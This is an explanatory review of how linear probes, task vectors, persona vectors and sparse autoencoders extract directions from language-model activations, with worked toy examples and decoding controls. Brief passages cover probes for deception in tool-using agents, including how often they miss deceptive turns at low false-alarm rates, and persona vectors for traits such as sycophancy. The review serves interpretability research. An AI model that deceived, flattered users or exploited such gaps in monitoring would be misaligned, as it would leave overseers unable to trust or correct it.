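# Linear probes, task vectors and persona vectors: what supervised directions reveal about language models

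## Activations, directions and the methods that find them

A large language model converts text into numbers, processes them through a stack of layers, and outputs a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. Anyone with the model's weights can inspect the intermediate numbers, which are the model's internal states. Linear probes, task vectors and persona vectors are three ways of searching these states. In each, a researcher first decides what to look for (such as whether a statement is true, which task a prompt demonstrates, or whether a reply flatters the user), then collects examples that differ in that respect and uses them to compute a direction in the space of internal states. Sparse autoencoders, the main alternative, learn thousands or millions of directions from unlabelled text, and people work out afterwards what each one represents. Both approaches belong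 to interpretability research, which tries to explain why a model behaves as it does, and researchers disagree about which serves that aim better.

### What a transformer computes

A transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, first splits its input into tokens, which may be words, punctuation marks or fragments of words. For example, a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, *Understanding Large Language Models*, 2026). The model looks up a vector for each token, and a series of layers then revises that vector using the text before it. The vector for "bat" may begin with traces of both the animal and the sports equipment. If "baseball" appears earlier in the passage, the layers can remove the traces of the animal. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then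 converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

Each layer has two parts. Attention heads carry information from one token's position to another's, and a multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network, transforms the information at each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector it works on; both add to it. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, write the update at a token as

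$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

where $h_\ell$ is the token's vector after layer $\ell$, $m_\ell$ is the output of the multilayer perceptron and $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of attention head $j$. Unrolled to the bottom of the stack, $h_\ell$ is the token's original vector plus everything that the layers so far have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. Every layer takes its input from it by a linear projection and returns its output by addition, and whatever one layer has added persists until another layer cancels it.

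An activation is the vector that a model computes at one layer for one token. Most work on directions uses activations from the residual stream. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, so a prompt of 100 tokens produces 3,200 activations, or about 13 million numbers. Each activation can draw only on its own token and earlier ones, so only the activations at the last position can draw on the whole prompt.

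### Reading a direction and writing one

Nothing in the architecture encourages individual numbers in the vector to represent single properties such as "French" or "angry". Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that touches it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Researchers therefore look for directions. A direction is a vector $d$ in activation space that someone takes to represent one property, and it may involve thousands of coordinates.

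To read a direction $d$, researchers take its dot product with the activation $h$, multiplying matching entries and adding up the results: $h \cdot d = \sum_i h_i d_i$. A large positive value means that the activation lies far along the direction. To write a direction, which is called steering, they replace $h$ with $h + \alpha d$ while the model runs, where $\alpha$ sets the strength, and the remaining layers process the altered vector. In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), for instance, the added direction was the average activation on hazards that the model had caught minus the average on hazards that it had missed. The opposite operation, ablation, removes from $h$ the part that lies along $d$.

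Both operations suit the architecture, since the layers read by linear projection and write by addition. This is a reason to try the method, but whether a given property has a direction must be tested. The assumption that many properties do is called the linear representation hypothesis. The directions need not be at right angles to one another. Models appear to store more concepts than they have dimensions by using overlapping directions, which is known as superposition.

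Two recipes for getting a direction out of labelled examples account for most of the literature. Logistic regression fits a weight vector $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$P(\text{property} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

comes out close to 1 on examples with the property and close to 0 on examples without it. The function $\sigma$ only squeezes the score into the range of a probability; the direction is $w$. The other recipe, difference of means, involves no fitting:

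$$d = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}$$

Here $\mu^{+}$ is the average activation on the examples with the property and $\mu^{-}$ the average on those without it. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compares difference of means with logistic regression. Difference of means depends only on the centres of the two groups, while logistic regression optimises over every training example and can find a direction that separates the groups better. Marks and Tegmark (2023) argue in *The Geometry of Truth* that the direction that separates the groups better can still be the wrong one.

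### Four film reviews

An imaginary model has a two-dimensional residual stream. Praise adds $(2, 0)$ to the activation and complaint adds $(-2, 0)$. Formal wording, which is unrelated to sentiment, adds $(1, 1)$, and slang adds $(-1, -1)$. A researcher who knows none of this collects four reviews, labels two positive and two negative, and records their activations.

| Invented review | Label | Activation | Score on $(4, 0)$ | Score on $(1, -1)$ |
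|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A work of considerable charm." | positive | $(3, 1)$ | 12 | 2 |
| "Loved it, total blast." | positive | $(1, -1)$ | 4 | 2 |
| "The screenplay is regrettably inert." | negative | $(-1, 1)$ | −4 | −2 |
| "What a snooze." | negative | $(-3, -1)$ | −12 | −2 |

The positive reviews average $(2, 0)$ and the negative ones $(-2, 0)$, so difference of means gives $(4, 0)$, exactly the direction in which the imaginary model stores sentiment. Its scores vary with formality but have the right signs. Logistic regression with no penalty on large weights instead converges toward the direction $(1, -1)$, which separates the groups by the widest gap. With $w = (1, -1)$ and $b = 0$, both positive reviews get a probability of about 0.88 and both negative ones about 0.12. Formality cancels out, so this detector's scores are more consistent than those from difference of means.

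The difference of means works better than the probe's direction for writing, which means changing an activation. Adding the difference of means, $(4, 0)$, to the activation for "What a snooze." gives $(1, -1)$, the activation for "Loved it, total blast." Adding twice the probe's direction, $(1, -1)$, instead gives $(-1, -3)$, which the probe scores as praise although it resembles none of the four reviews. A good direction for reading may therefore be a poor one for writing. Marks and Tegmark describe the same geometry with truth in place of sentiment. When the goal is only to classify more data of the same kind, they suggest multiplying the difference of means by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which records how the activations spread around their group averages. This tilts the boundary to allow for the interfering property.

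Neither method can correct for badly chosen examples. Suppose the researcher had collected only the formal praise and the slangy complaint. Both methods would then return a direction along $(6, 2)$, which blends sentiment and formality, and both would classify the training examples perfectly. The researcher could discover the mistake only by testing the direction on other reviews. Most of the controls in the probing literature address some version of this problem.

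Sentiment in real models looks partly like the toy case. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that a single direction captures most of it across a range of models. It also found sentiment at commas and names as well as on emotional words, so it matters which tokens a probe reads. Marks and Tegmark read the punctuation mark that ends a statement. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) averages over the last eight tokens of a prompt, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) defines its simplest probe as an average over every token. Sentiment may also not have a single fixed direction. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that the direction for one concept shifts with the data and how the probe is trained, and suggests that how a text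 uses sentiment may account for part of the variation.

### Where the labels come from

A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression that a researcher trains on activations to predict a label describing the text. The idea dates back to Alain and Bengio in 2016. Marks and Tegmark filled templates such as "The city of [city] is in [country]" with right and wrong countries, labeled each statement true or false, and trained probes to predict these labels. A probe outputs a number without changing the model's computation.

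A task vector comes from a prompt that demonstrates a task. Given the text "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a model will answer "Yellow", having picked up the rule from two examples with no change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, took the activation at the final arrow of such a prompt and inserted it while the model processed a new prompt without examples. The model mostly carried out the demonstrated task. Todd and colleagues built a variant, the function vector, by summing the average outputs of the few attention heads that matter most for such tasks. Both methods are supervised, although neither trains a classifier, because a researcher picks the task, supplies the right answers in the examples and groups the prompts by task. Todd and colleagues also used the correct answers to select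 prompts, keeping only those on which the model ranked the correct answer first.

The name "task vector" has another meaning, and the two are easy to confuse. Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues coined it in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) for a difference between two sets of weights:

$$\tau = \theta_{\text{fine-tuned}} - \theta_{\text{pre-trained}}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all of a model's parameters, before and after further training on a task. Applying $\tau$ permanently changes those parameters. The task vector of Hendel and colleagues is instead a single activation from an unchanged model running on a prompt, and it affects the model only while someone keeps inserting it. They acknowledge in a footnote that they are overloading the term. From here on, "task vector" always means the activation.

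A persona vector's label describes the model's own response. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) starts from the name of a trait, such as "evil" or "sycophancy", and a short description. Prompts then elicit responses that show the trait and responses that do not, and the vector is the difference between the average activations of the two groups. The supervision comes from the choice of trait, the opposing prompts and, usually, a second model that grades the responses. In *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini rated each response for the trait from 0 to 100, and a pair of responses counted only if the one meant to show the trait scored at least 50 and the other scored below 50. Automation makes the procedure practical on a large scale, and *The Assistant Axis* (2026) applied much the same one to 240 traits. Each vector therefore depends on which responses the grading model scores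 as "evil" or "dramatic".

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a few entries of a large dictionary of directions. It has an encoder and a decoder:

$$z = g(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}} z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder turns an activation $h$ into a much longer list of strengths $z$, and the function $g$ sets the negative or small ones to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining strength by that entry's direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds up the results to get the reconstruction $\hat{h}$. An SAE feature is one entry of the dictionary, with its direction and its strength on each token. Training minimises a loss with two terms:

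$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_0$$

The squared error makes $z$ preserve the information in the activation. Without it, the encoder could minimise the sparsity term by setting every feature to zero. The other term counts the active features, and $\lambda$ sets how much each one adds to the loss. Without this term, a dictionary larger than the activation could copy its input through in any number of uninformative ways. A count is hard to optimise, so many SAEs penalise the sum of the feature strengths instead. This also shrinks the strengths, as Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) note in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoided the penalty by keeping a fixed number of features per activation, and trained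 a dictionary of 16 million entries on activations from GPT-4.

The reconstruction loss does not measure meaning. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, points out that if two features always occur together in the data, no reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions. The same problem arose in the earlier example, where praise was always formal. A researcher with labels can at least look for enthusiastic praise written in slang.

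Researchers label SAE features after training. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses a language model to generate a description of each feature from ten documents on which it was active and ten on which it was not. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat any such description as a hypothesis, weakly supported if it rests on selected activating examples and better supported if it predicts where the feature will and will not fire on unseen text, including near misses. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled data instead of a language model. For each Stack Exchange post, they measured the share of tokens on which a feature fired, and they matched features to the tags that users had given the posts.

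Jørgensen and Hansen regard an SAE as "a set of linear probes without known labels", and the formula for a feature supports this. The strength of feature $i$ is $g(w_i \cdot h + b_i)$, where $w_i$ is a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$. As in logistic regression, this is a dot product plus a constant, passed through a nonlinear function. The methods differ in the order of work. A researcher training a probe chooses the concept first and gets a direction for it, even if the model doesn't use the concept. An SAE produces the directions first and someone labels them later, with no guarantee that the concept of interest is among them. But if researchers use labelled posts to decide which feature stands for "baseball", the SAE pipeline is also supervised at the selection stage. Comparing a probe that uses a thousand labels with an SAE feature that uses none therefore measures the value of the labels as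 well as the quality of the directions.

### Scoring a direction

The usual measure of a detector is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The film reviews in the table form four pairs of one positive and one negative review. The positive review scores higher in all four, so the AUROC is 1. If it scored higher in only three, the AUROC would be 0.75.

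AUROC summarises how well a probe ranks positive examples above negative ones, but a monitor also needs an alarm threshold. The threshold determines the false-positive rate, which is the share of negative examples that set off the alarm. A probe with a high AUROC can still miss many positives when the false-positive rate is kept low. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in tool-using agents, tested a linear probe for falsification by replaying agents' transcripts through a model and reading its activations at layer 27. The AUROC was 0.979. With the threshold set for a 2% false-positive rate on neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the positive transcripts, and at 1% it caught 18.9%. Even the 1% setting would raise 10,000 false alarms in a million harmless turns.

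All such figures are informative only when measured on held-out data, meaning examples that weren't used to fit the direction. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a flat boundary can split up to 4,097 points in general position according to any labelling, so a probe can score perfectly on a few hundred training examples even if their labels are random. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), whose probes are fitted on just 16 pairs of prompts, reports AUROC on held-out prompts and compares several of its other results with those from a random direction. Held-out examples from the same source as the training data still share its quirks. A probe fitted on the formal praise and slangy complaint would pass a test on more of the same, but it would misclassify praise in slang twice as heavy as the table's. The activation for that praise is $(2, 0) + (-2, -2) = (0, -2)$, which scores −4 on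 $(6, 2)$, so the probe labels it a complaint. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a method was fitted on and the data it is used on.

A high score on held-out data establishes prediction, but Lamsiyah and colleagues insist that prediction, mechanism and control each need separate evidence. Mathematical theory can show what a successful linear readout implies under stated assumptions. Decoding studies with controls test which labels can be recovered from activations and whether something simpler would explain the success. Transfer tests repeat this on data unlike the training set. Intervention studies add or ablate a direction and measure the effect on the output. A direction that detects a property well can fail to control it, as the title of *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) indicates. Shared benchmarks compare supervised directions and SAEs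 on the same task. SAEs should, at least in theory, be better suited to finding causes that nobody labelled in advance, because they learn features before anyone labels them. Finally, some evidence comes from use in deployed and pre-release models, where a direction has to work on inputs that its developers did not write.

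## What a successful linear readout proves in theory

A linear probe's high score on held-out data shows that some weighted sum of the activation's coordinates tracks the label. It doesn't show that training gave the model a representation of the property, or that the probe's weights are the direction to move the activation in to change that property, though researchers usually want to conclude both. Two-dimensional examples are enough to show most of the ways these inferences can fail.

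### Random networks with readable activations

Suppose a network applies thousands of random nonlinear functions to its input, such as cosines of randomly weighted sums, and never learns anything. With enough of these functions, a weighted sum of them can approximate almost any smooth property of the input. The result is an old one in machine learning, and Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, turn it into a warning about probes. For $k$ properties and $d$ random features, they show that a linear readout with a mean squared error of at most $\epsilon$ exists, with probability at least $1-\delta$, whenever

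$$d \ge \frac{k K^2 R^2}{\epsilon\,\delta}$$

Here $K$ bounds the size of any one random feature, and $R$ bounds how complicated the properties are as functions of the input. The proof uses the fact that each property equals a weighted average over the infinite population of possible random features. Averaging over a sample of $d$ features instead leaves a squared error that shrinks in proportion to $1/d$.

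The proposition guarantees that good weights exist, but not that a researcher could find them from a few hundred labels, and it isn't very informative when $R$ is enormous. Whether "The city of Lyon is in Spain" is true depends on facts that the sentence doesn't contain, so it would be surprising if a probe on a random network classified unseen cities correctly. The proposition is a stronger reason for caution about properties on the surface of a text, such as its language or topic.

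Kutluozen and colleagues contrast the random network with what they call a linear world model, which satisfies

$$f(x) = W\tilde z(x) + \mu + \varepsilon(x), \qquad \mathbb{E}[\varepsilon \tilde z^{\top}] = 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\lVert \varepsilon \rVert^2 \le \sigma^2 \lVert W \rVert_F^2$$

In this definition, $f(x)$ is the activation for input $x$, $\mu$ is a constant vector, and $\tilde z$ holds the properties of interest (the "latents"), rescaled to have mean zero, unit variance and no correlation with one another. The remainder $\varepsilon$ is uncorrelated with the latents. Since $\lVert W \rVert_F^2$ is the variance that the latents contribute to the activation, $\sigma^2$ limits how large the remainder can be relative to that contribution. When $\sigma^2$ is small, most of the variation in the activations comes from the latents, which is a much stronger condition than the latents being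 readable.

To test it, they run the probe backwards. An ordinary probe predicts the latents from the activation, and its forward $R^2$ is the share of the latents' variance that it explains. Reverse predictivity is the share of the activation's variance that the best linear prediction from the latents explains:

$$R^2_{\text{rev}} = 1 - \frac{\min_{A,\mu}\, \mathbb{E}\lVert f(x) - A z(x) - \mu \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert f(x) - \mathbb{E} f \rVert^2}$$

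The forward and reverse $R^2$ can differ greatly. Suppose a network copies two latents of unit variance into two coordinates and fills 98 more with unit-variance values uncorrelated with the latents. A linear probe recovers the latents perfectly, so the forward $R^2$ is 1. But the latents explain only 2 of the 100 units of variance in the activations, so the reverse $R^2$ is 0.02.

In their simulation, Kutluozen and colleagues drew pairs of numbers from a square, passed each pair through 256 fixed random cosines, and fed the result to a two-layer network. They left one network at its random starting weights. They trained others to report the original pair through a linear readout, with or without weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. By a width of about 100, a probe could read the pair from the random network almost perfectly. At a width of 1,024 they found:

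| Network | Forward $R^2$ | Reverse $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Trained, with weight decay | 1.000 | 0.9935 |
| Trained, without weight decay | 1.000 | 0.7841 |
| Random weights | about 1 | about 0.2 |

The probe can't distinguish these networks. Even when a network was trained to output the two numbers, they dominated its activations only with weight decay. This is probably because reading a number from a low-variance direction takes large readout weights. Weight decay penalizes large weights, which pushes the numbers into high-variance directions.

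The rest of their evidence comes from vision models, not language models. They rendered simple scenes of people and animals in two drawing styles and probed DINOv3-B/16, a pretrained image model, for 12 coordinates giving the objects' positions. The forward $R^2$ was 0.88. The same architecture with random weights reached 0.33, or 0.66 once they tuned the probe's penalty, which is high for an untrained network. Reverse $R^2$ separated the two more sharply, at 0.18 for the pretrained model and 0.02 for the random one. Probes trained on one drawing style partly transferred to the other, with the correlation between predicted and true positions falling from 0.91 to 0.65 for the pretrained model and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the random one. So pretraining had added structure, though far less than a linear world model requires. Larger models in the family were further from that ideal. Between the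 smallest and the largest, forward $R^2$ rose from 0.855 to 0.914 while reverse $R^2$ fell from 0.257 to 0.169. Pretraining also didn't always improve both scores. On two standard image benchmarks, dSprites and MPI3D, pretrained models had better forward scores than random ones but worse reverse scores.

The reverse test needs adjusting before it is applied to a single concept in a language model. For one property, reverse $R^2$ can't exceed the share of variance along the activations' largest principal direction. A residual stream holds thousands of concepts, each with a small share of the variance, so a perfectly good truth direction would score close to zero. Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure undercounts properties stored along low-variance or overlapping directions. The baseline is still useful for single concepts, since a probe's score on a trained model is more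 informative when compared with its score on the same architecture with random weights. This comparison is related to the control tasks of the decoding literature.

### Reading and writing need different directions

The invented film reviews showed that a good direction for reading a property may be a poor one for writing it, and the general case is hardly longer. Let every activation be

$$x = s\,(1, 0) + n\,(1, 1)$$

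where $s$ is $+1$ or $-1$ and is the property of interest, and $n$ is an unrelated quantity drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 2. In coordinates, $x = (s + n,\; n)$.

The distractor $n$ averages zero in both groups, so the group means are $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$, and their difference is $(2, 0)$. The activation moves along this direction when $s$ changes, but a dot product with $(1, 0)$ gives $s + n$, which includes the distractor. The difference in this score between a random positive example and a random negative one has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{4 + 4} \approx 2.83$. The positive example therefore scores higher with probability $\Phi(2/2.83) \approx 0.76$, which is the AUROC, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A dot product with $(1, -1)$ gives $s + n - n = s$, so its AUROC is 1.

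The order of the two directions reverses for writing. If an activation has $s = -1$, adding $(2, 0)$ changes $s$ to $+1$ and leaves $n$ unchanged. Adding $(1, -1)$ also changes $s$ to $+1$, but it lowers $n$ by 1, because the second coordinate records only $n$. If later layers use $n$ and ignore $s$, adding $(1, -1)$ will still change the model's output, and a researcher who watches only the output could easily attribute the change to $s$.

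Ablation has the same problem, because the direction that detects $s$ perfectly, $(1, -1)$, is worse for deleting $s$ than $(1, 0)$. Removing the part of $x$ that lies along $(1, -1)$ leaves $(n + s/2)(1, 1)$, which still predicts $s$ with an AUROC of about 0.64. Removing the part along $(1, 0)$ leaves $(0, n)$, which contains no trace of $s$, though this also removes some information about how $n$ was stored.

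Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, worked out this distinction for brain recordings. In their version one sensor records a brain signal plus the patient's heartbeat, and a second sensor records only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second from the first and so gives both equal weight. A surgeon who took large weights as a sign of where the signal is would cut under a sensor that never picked it up. They call the reading direction a filter and the writing direction a pattern, and they prove that each set of filters has exactly one matching set of patterns. For a single filter $w$ it is

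$$a = \frac{\Sigma_x w}{w^{\top} \Sigma_x w}$$

where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix of the recordings, or here of the activations. In the example,

$$\Sigma_x = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma_x \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the denominator is 1, so the formula converts the perfect readout into the correct writing direction. Multiplying by the inverse of $\Sigma_x$ goes back the other way, much as Marks and Tegmark do when they want a classifier out of a difference of means.

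By the same algebra, difference of means is a sensible default for steering. The covariance between the activations and a two-valued label is proportional to the difference of the group means, and Haufe and colleagues show that for least-squares regression this covariance gives the pattern exactly. Badly chosen examples still spoil the result, as they did with the film reviews, and even a correct pattern describes only how a property shows up in the activations. Interventions are needed to test whether any later layer uses it.

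### Concepts that are present but not linearly readable

In both arguments so far, a linear readout exists and people read too much into it. Superposition can cause the opposite error, where a probe fails on a concept that the model does store along a direction. For example, a model might store three concepts in two dimensions. Anger adds $(1, 0)$ to the activation, French adds $(0, 1)$ and legal language adds $(-1, -1)$, each multiplied by its strength in the text.

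An angry message in heavy French gives $(1, 2)$, and an angry message dense with legal language gives $(-1, -2)$. A message with no anger, French or legal language gives $(0, 0)$, halfway between them. A linear probe's score at a halfway point is the average of its scores at the two ends, so any probe that puts both angry messages above its threshold also puts the third message above it. No linear probe for anger can therefore classify all three correctly. The activations still determine whether a message is angry, provided that strengths are never negative and no text contains more than two of the concepts. For example, $(1, 2)$ can then only come from one unit of anger and two of French.

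Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, put this as the difference between linear representation and linear accessibility. They write the activation as $h = Dz$, where the columns of the dictionary $D$ are the concepts' directions and $z$ holds their strengths. With more concepts than dimensions, infinitely many $z$ fit the same $h$. Sparse coding picks one by preferring few active concepts:

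$$\hat z = \arg\min_{z}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert h - Dz \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

An algorithm called FISTA solves this separately for each input. It starts with every strength at zero. It then adjusts the strengths to reduce the reconstruction error and shrinks them all towards zero, repeating these two steps a hundred times or more. An SAE instead has an encoder trained to produce much the same answer in one pass.

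How much this should worry anyone who uses probes depends on how many concepts share the space. For a million concepts with 100 active at once, Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that nonlinear recovery requires about 920 dimensions and approximate linear recovery about 20,000. A residual stream of 4,096 dimensions falls between the two. These estimates are rough because the concept counts are assumptions and the formulas' unknown constants are set to 1. In the paper's simulations, the constant for nonlinear recovery is closer to 2, which raises 920 to about 1,840, and nobody estimates the constant for linear recovery. The linear figure also applies to reading out every concept, whereas a researcher using a probe needs only one, and a model could well devote more of the space to an important concept than to others.

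Crowding does the most damage when concepts appear in combinations missing from the training data. In the toy model, suppose a researcher trains a probe on angry French, at $(1, 1)$, and calm legal French, at $(-1, 0)$. The direction from the calm example to the angry one is $(2, 1)$, and the boundary is at a score of 0.5. An angry legal letter in English, at $(0, -1)$, scores $-1$, so the probe classifies it as calm.

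Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this on synthetic data. They generated sparse vectors of concept strengths and mixed them through a random matrix into fewer dimensions. The task was to predict from the result whether the first concept's strength was above 0.5. That concept occurred only alongside concepts from the first half of the list in training, and only alongside concepts from the second half in testing. With the true dictionary, sparse coding got about 97% of the new combinations right at every size up to 10,000 concepts, which shows that the information had survived the mixing. With a dictionary learned from data, it scored 92% at sizes up to 500 concepts, compared with 83% for the linear probe. The gap was wider on 100 concepts in 47 dimensions with at least 1,000 training examples, where sparse coding scored 88% and the probe 68%.

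The advantage disappeared at larger sizes. By 10,000 concepts, the strengths recovered with a learned dictionary had a correlation of only about 0.3 with the true strengths, and the linear probe classified better. The SAEs had no consistent advantage over the probe at any size. With 5,000 concepts and 10 active, even an SAE that always selected 10 features selected correctly only about 3% of the time.

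Barin-Pacela and colleagues give two explanations for the SAEs' failure. In the abstract printed in the conference proceedings, they attribute it to the one-pass encoder and claim that solving for each input separately helps substantially, even with an SAE's own dictionary. In the updated full text, they attribute it to the dictionary. Running FISTA on the SAE's directions left the correlation with the true strengths at roughly 0.15 to 0.4, about the same as with the encoder, while sparse coding that learned its own dictionary reached 0.75 to 0.95. In an appendix, they still report some gains on new combinations from replacing the encoder with FISTA. The second explanation is supported by more direct measurements, since most of the SAEs' directions differed visibly from the true ones, but the question is not settled.

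There is little evidence from real language models. On eight text-classification datasets with activations from Gemma-2-2B, sparse coding averaged 95.8%, the linear probe 95.6% and the SAE 94.6%. These tests don't withhold any combination of concepts, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public benchmark that does. The failure on new combinations was therefore shown only on synthetic data, though it is a reason to look for the same failure elsewhere. In a partial parallel from vision, *Beyond Decodability* reports that image models trained from scratch often have linearly decodable features but lack the linear structure needed to handle unseen combinations, and that this structure appears only when the training data are diverse.

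### Why linear readouts might exist at all

The synthetic experiments placed concepts along random directions. Training a language model need not do that, since later layers have to recover the information, largely through linear maps. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) build an argument on this in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*. Besides the additive residual stream, they assume that attention heads carry information between positions linearly, that the model uses the same weights at every position, and that the final token scores are a linear function of the last vector. These assumptions fit standard transformers, apart from a rescaling step before the final scores.

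They call a feature "communicable" if it occurs in more than one context and some fixed linear function of the model's output recovers it. In symbols, there is a vector $\phi$ such that

$$\phi^{\top} W_U\, h(c) = g(f(c)) \quad \text{for every context } c$$

where $h(c)$ is the activation in context $c$, $W_U$ is the matrix that turns it into token scores, $f(c)$ is the feature's value and $g$ is any function of that value. Now let $w = W_U^{\top}\phi$. The dot product $w \cdot h(c)$ must be the same in all contexts that share a value of the feature, so those contexts can differ only at right angles to $w$. The information about the feature therefore lies in a subspace that doesn't depend on the context. The phrase "the country of the Eiffel Tower" should have a component in common with the word "France".

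The proof is sound, but the definition already assumes linear readability. The theorem shows what follows if a feature is linearly readable, but does not explain why deception or sycophancy would be linearly readable. The random network in the simulation nearly meets an equivalent condition.

A second argument in the paper does more to explain where shared directions come from. A model's vocabulary is far larger than its number of dimensions, so the tokens can't all have output directions at right angles to one another. If tokens share attributes and each context involves only a few, the efficient solution is to build each token's output vector out of common parts:

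$$w_t = \sum_{f \in F_t} \alpha_{t,f}\, d_f$$

where $F_t$ is the set of features that token $t$ has, $d_f$ is the direction for feature $f$ and $\alpha_{t,f}$ is its weight. Training then favours a direction for anything that helps to predict many different tokens, which plausibly includes sentiment, language and topic. But this economy is also what packs concepts into overlapping directions. When Saurez and colleagues derive a rule for detecting a feature by dot product, they have to assume that everything else in the activation is nearly at right angles to it. That is the assumption that fails in the example of anger, French and legal language.

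In Llama 3 8B, they compared the vector for a class name, such as a country or an animal, with the average vector for prompts that only implied the class. Across four datasets, the name's vector was closer to the average for its own class than to those for the other classes in 86% to 98% of attention heads. This is some evidence for a shared component, but the test measures only relative similarity, so the result is possible even if most of the vector is not shared.

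In their other experiment, they trained a two-layer transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, with a small nonlinear network in place of the usual linear output layer. The model reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same hidden states reached about 20%. Random guessing would reach about 1%. In some training runs the model arranged the numbers around a circle, a solution known from earlier work on modular arithmetic, and the probe succeeded in exactly those runs.

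Yibo Jiang and colleagues argued in 2024 that linear structure comes from next-token prediction and the implicit bias of gradient descent. Saurez and colleagues take the failed probes as evidence that the linear output layer matters too. One small task can't show how much each contributes, and both could matter in a full-sized model. The result also suggests that linear probes might miss some properties in the middle of a network. Every layer of a language model contains a multilayer perceptron, which processes activations nonlinearly, and a linear probe could miss a property that only those perceptrons use.

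## Decoding studies and their controls

A decoding study trains a probe on activations from a real model and reports how well it predicts the labels of held-out examples. That score means little without an estimate of what the same probe would have scored for uninteresting reasons, such as memorising which words go with which label. Most of the controls date from 2018 to 2020, when researchers were probing for grammar in models far smaller than today's, but they apply just as well to probes for truth or toxicity.

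### A probe on every layer

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, trained a separate linear classifier, or probe, on the output of each layer of image-recognition networks. Each probe was trained on the same classification task as the network, without affecting the network itself. In ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, the probes' error fell at almost every step, from 99% on the input to 31% after the last of 16 blocks.

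It's tempting to read this curve as the network gathering information about the picture, but that can't be right. Each layer computes its output from the layer before, so it can't know more about the category than that layer did. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of the bytes in the image file. The bytes contain at least as much information, but only the photograph is any use to someone standing in front of the lion. A falling error curve shows that the category is becoming easier for a linear classifier to read. (In a language model, a curve for a single token can also reflect new information, because attention heads bring it in from other positions.)

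Part of the ResNet-50 curve has a duller explanation. To keep the probes small, Alain and Bengio averaged each channel of a layer over the whole image, and later layers have more channels. The probe on the input therefore saw 3 numbers and the probe on the last block saw 2,048. A fairer test is to compare blocks with the same number of channels, and there too the error falls:

| Channels | Probe error after the first such block | After the last such block |
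|---|---|---|
| 256 | 94% | 88% |
| 512 | 87% | 76% |
| 1,024 | 77% | 51% |
| 2,048 | 41% | 31% |

Two smaller experiments in Alain and Bengio's paper anticipated later disputes. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, the probes' error dropped from 8% to 2% across layers with random, untrained weights. In a 128-layer network, they added a connection that bypassed the first half. The network then trained successfully, but the probes showed that no useful signal was passing through the bypassed layers.

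### Place, time and the Othello board

Some of the best-known decoding results from language models come from *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023). Gurnee and Tegmark ran the names of tens of thousands of places, historical figures, artworks and news headlines through the Llama-2 models and recorded the residual stream at each name's last token. They then fitted a linear regression, with a penalty on large weights, to predict latitude and longitude or a date. The scores below are $R^2$ on held-out names, from a layer 60% of the way up the model.

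| Dataset | Names | Llama-2-7b | Llama-2-70b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.911 |
| Places in the US | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.864 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books (release date) | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.885 |
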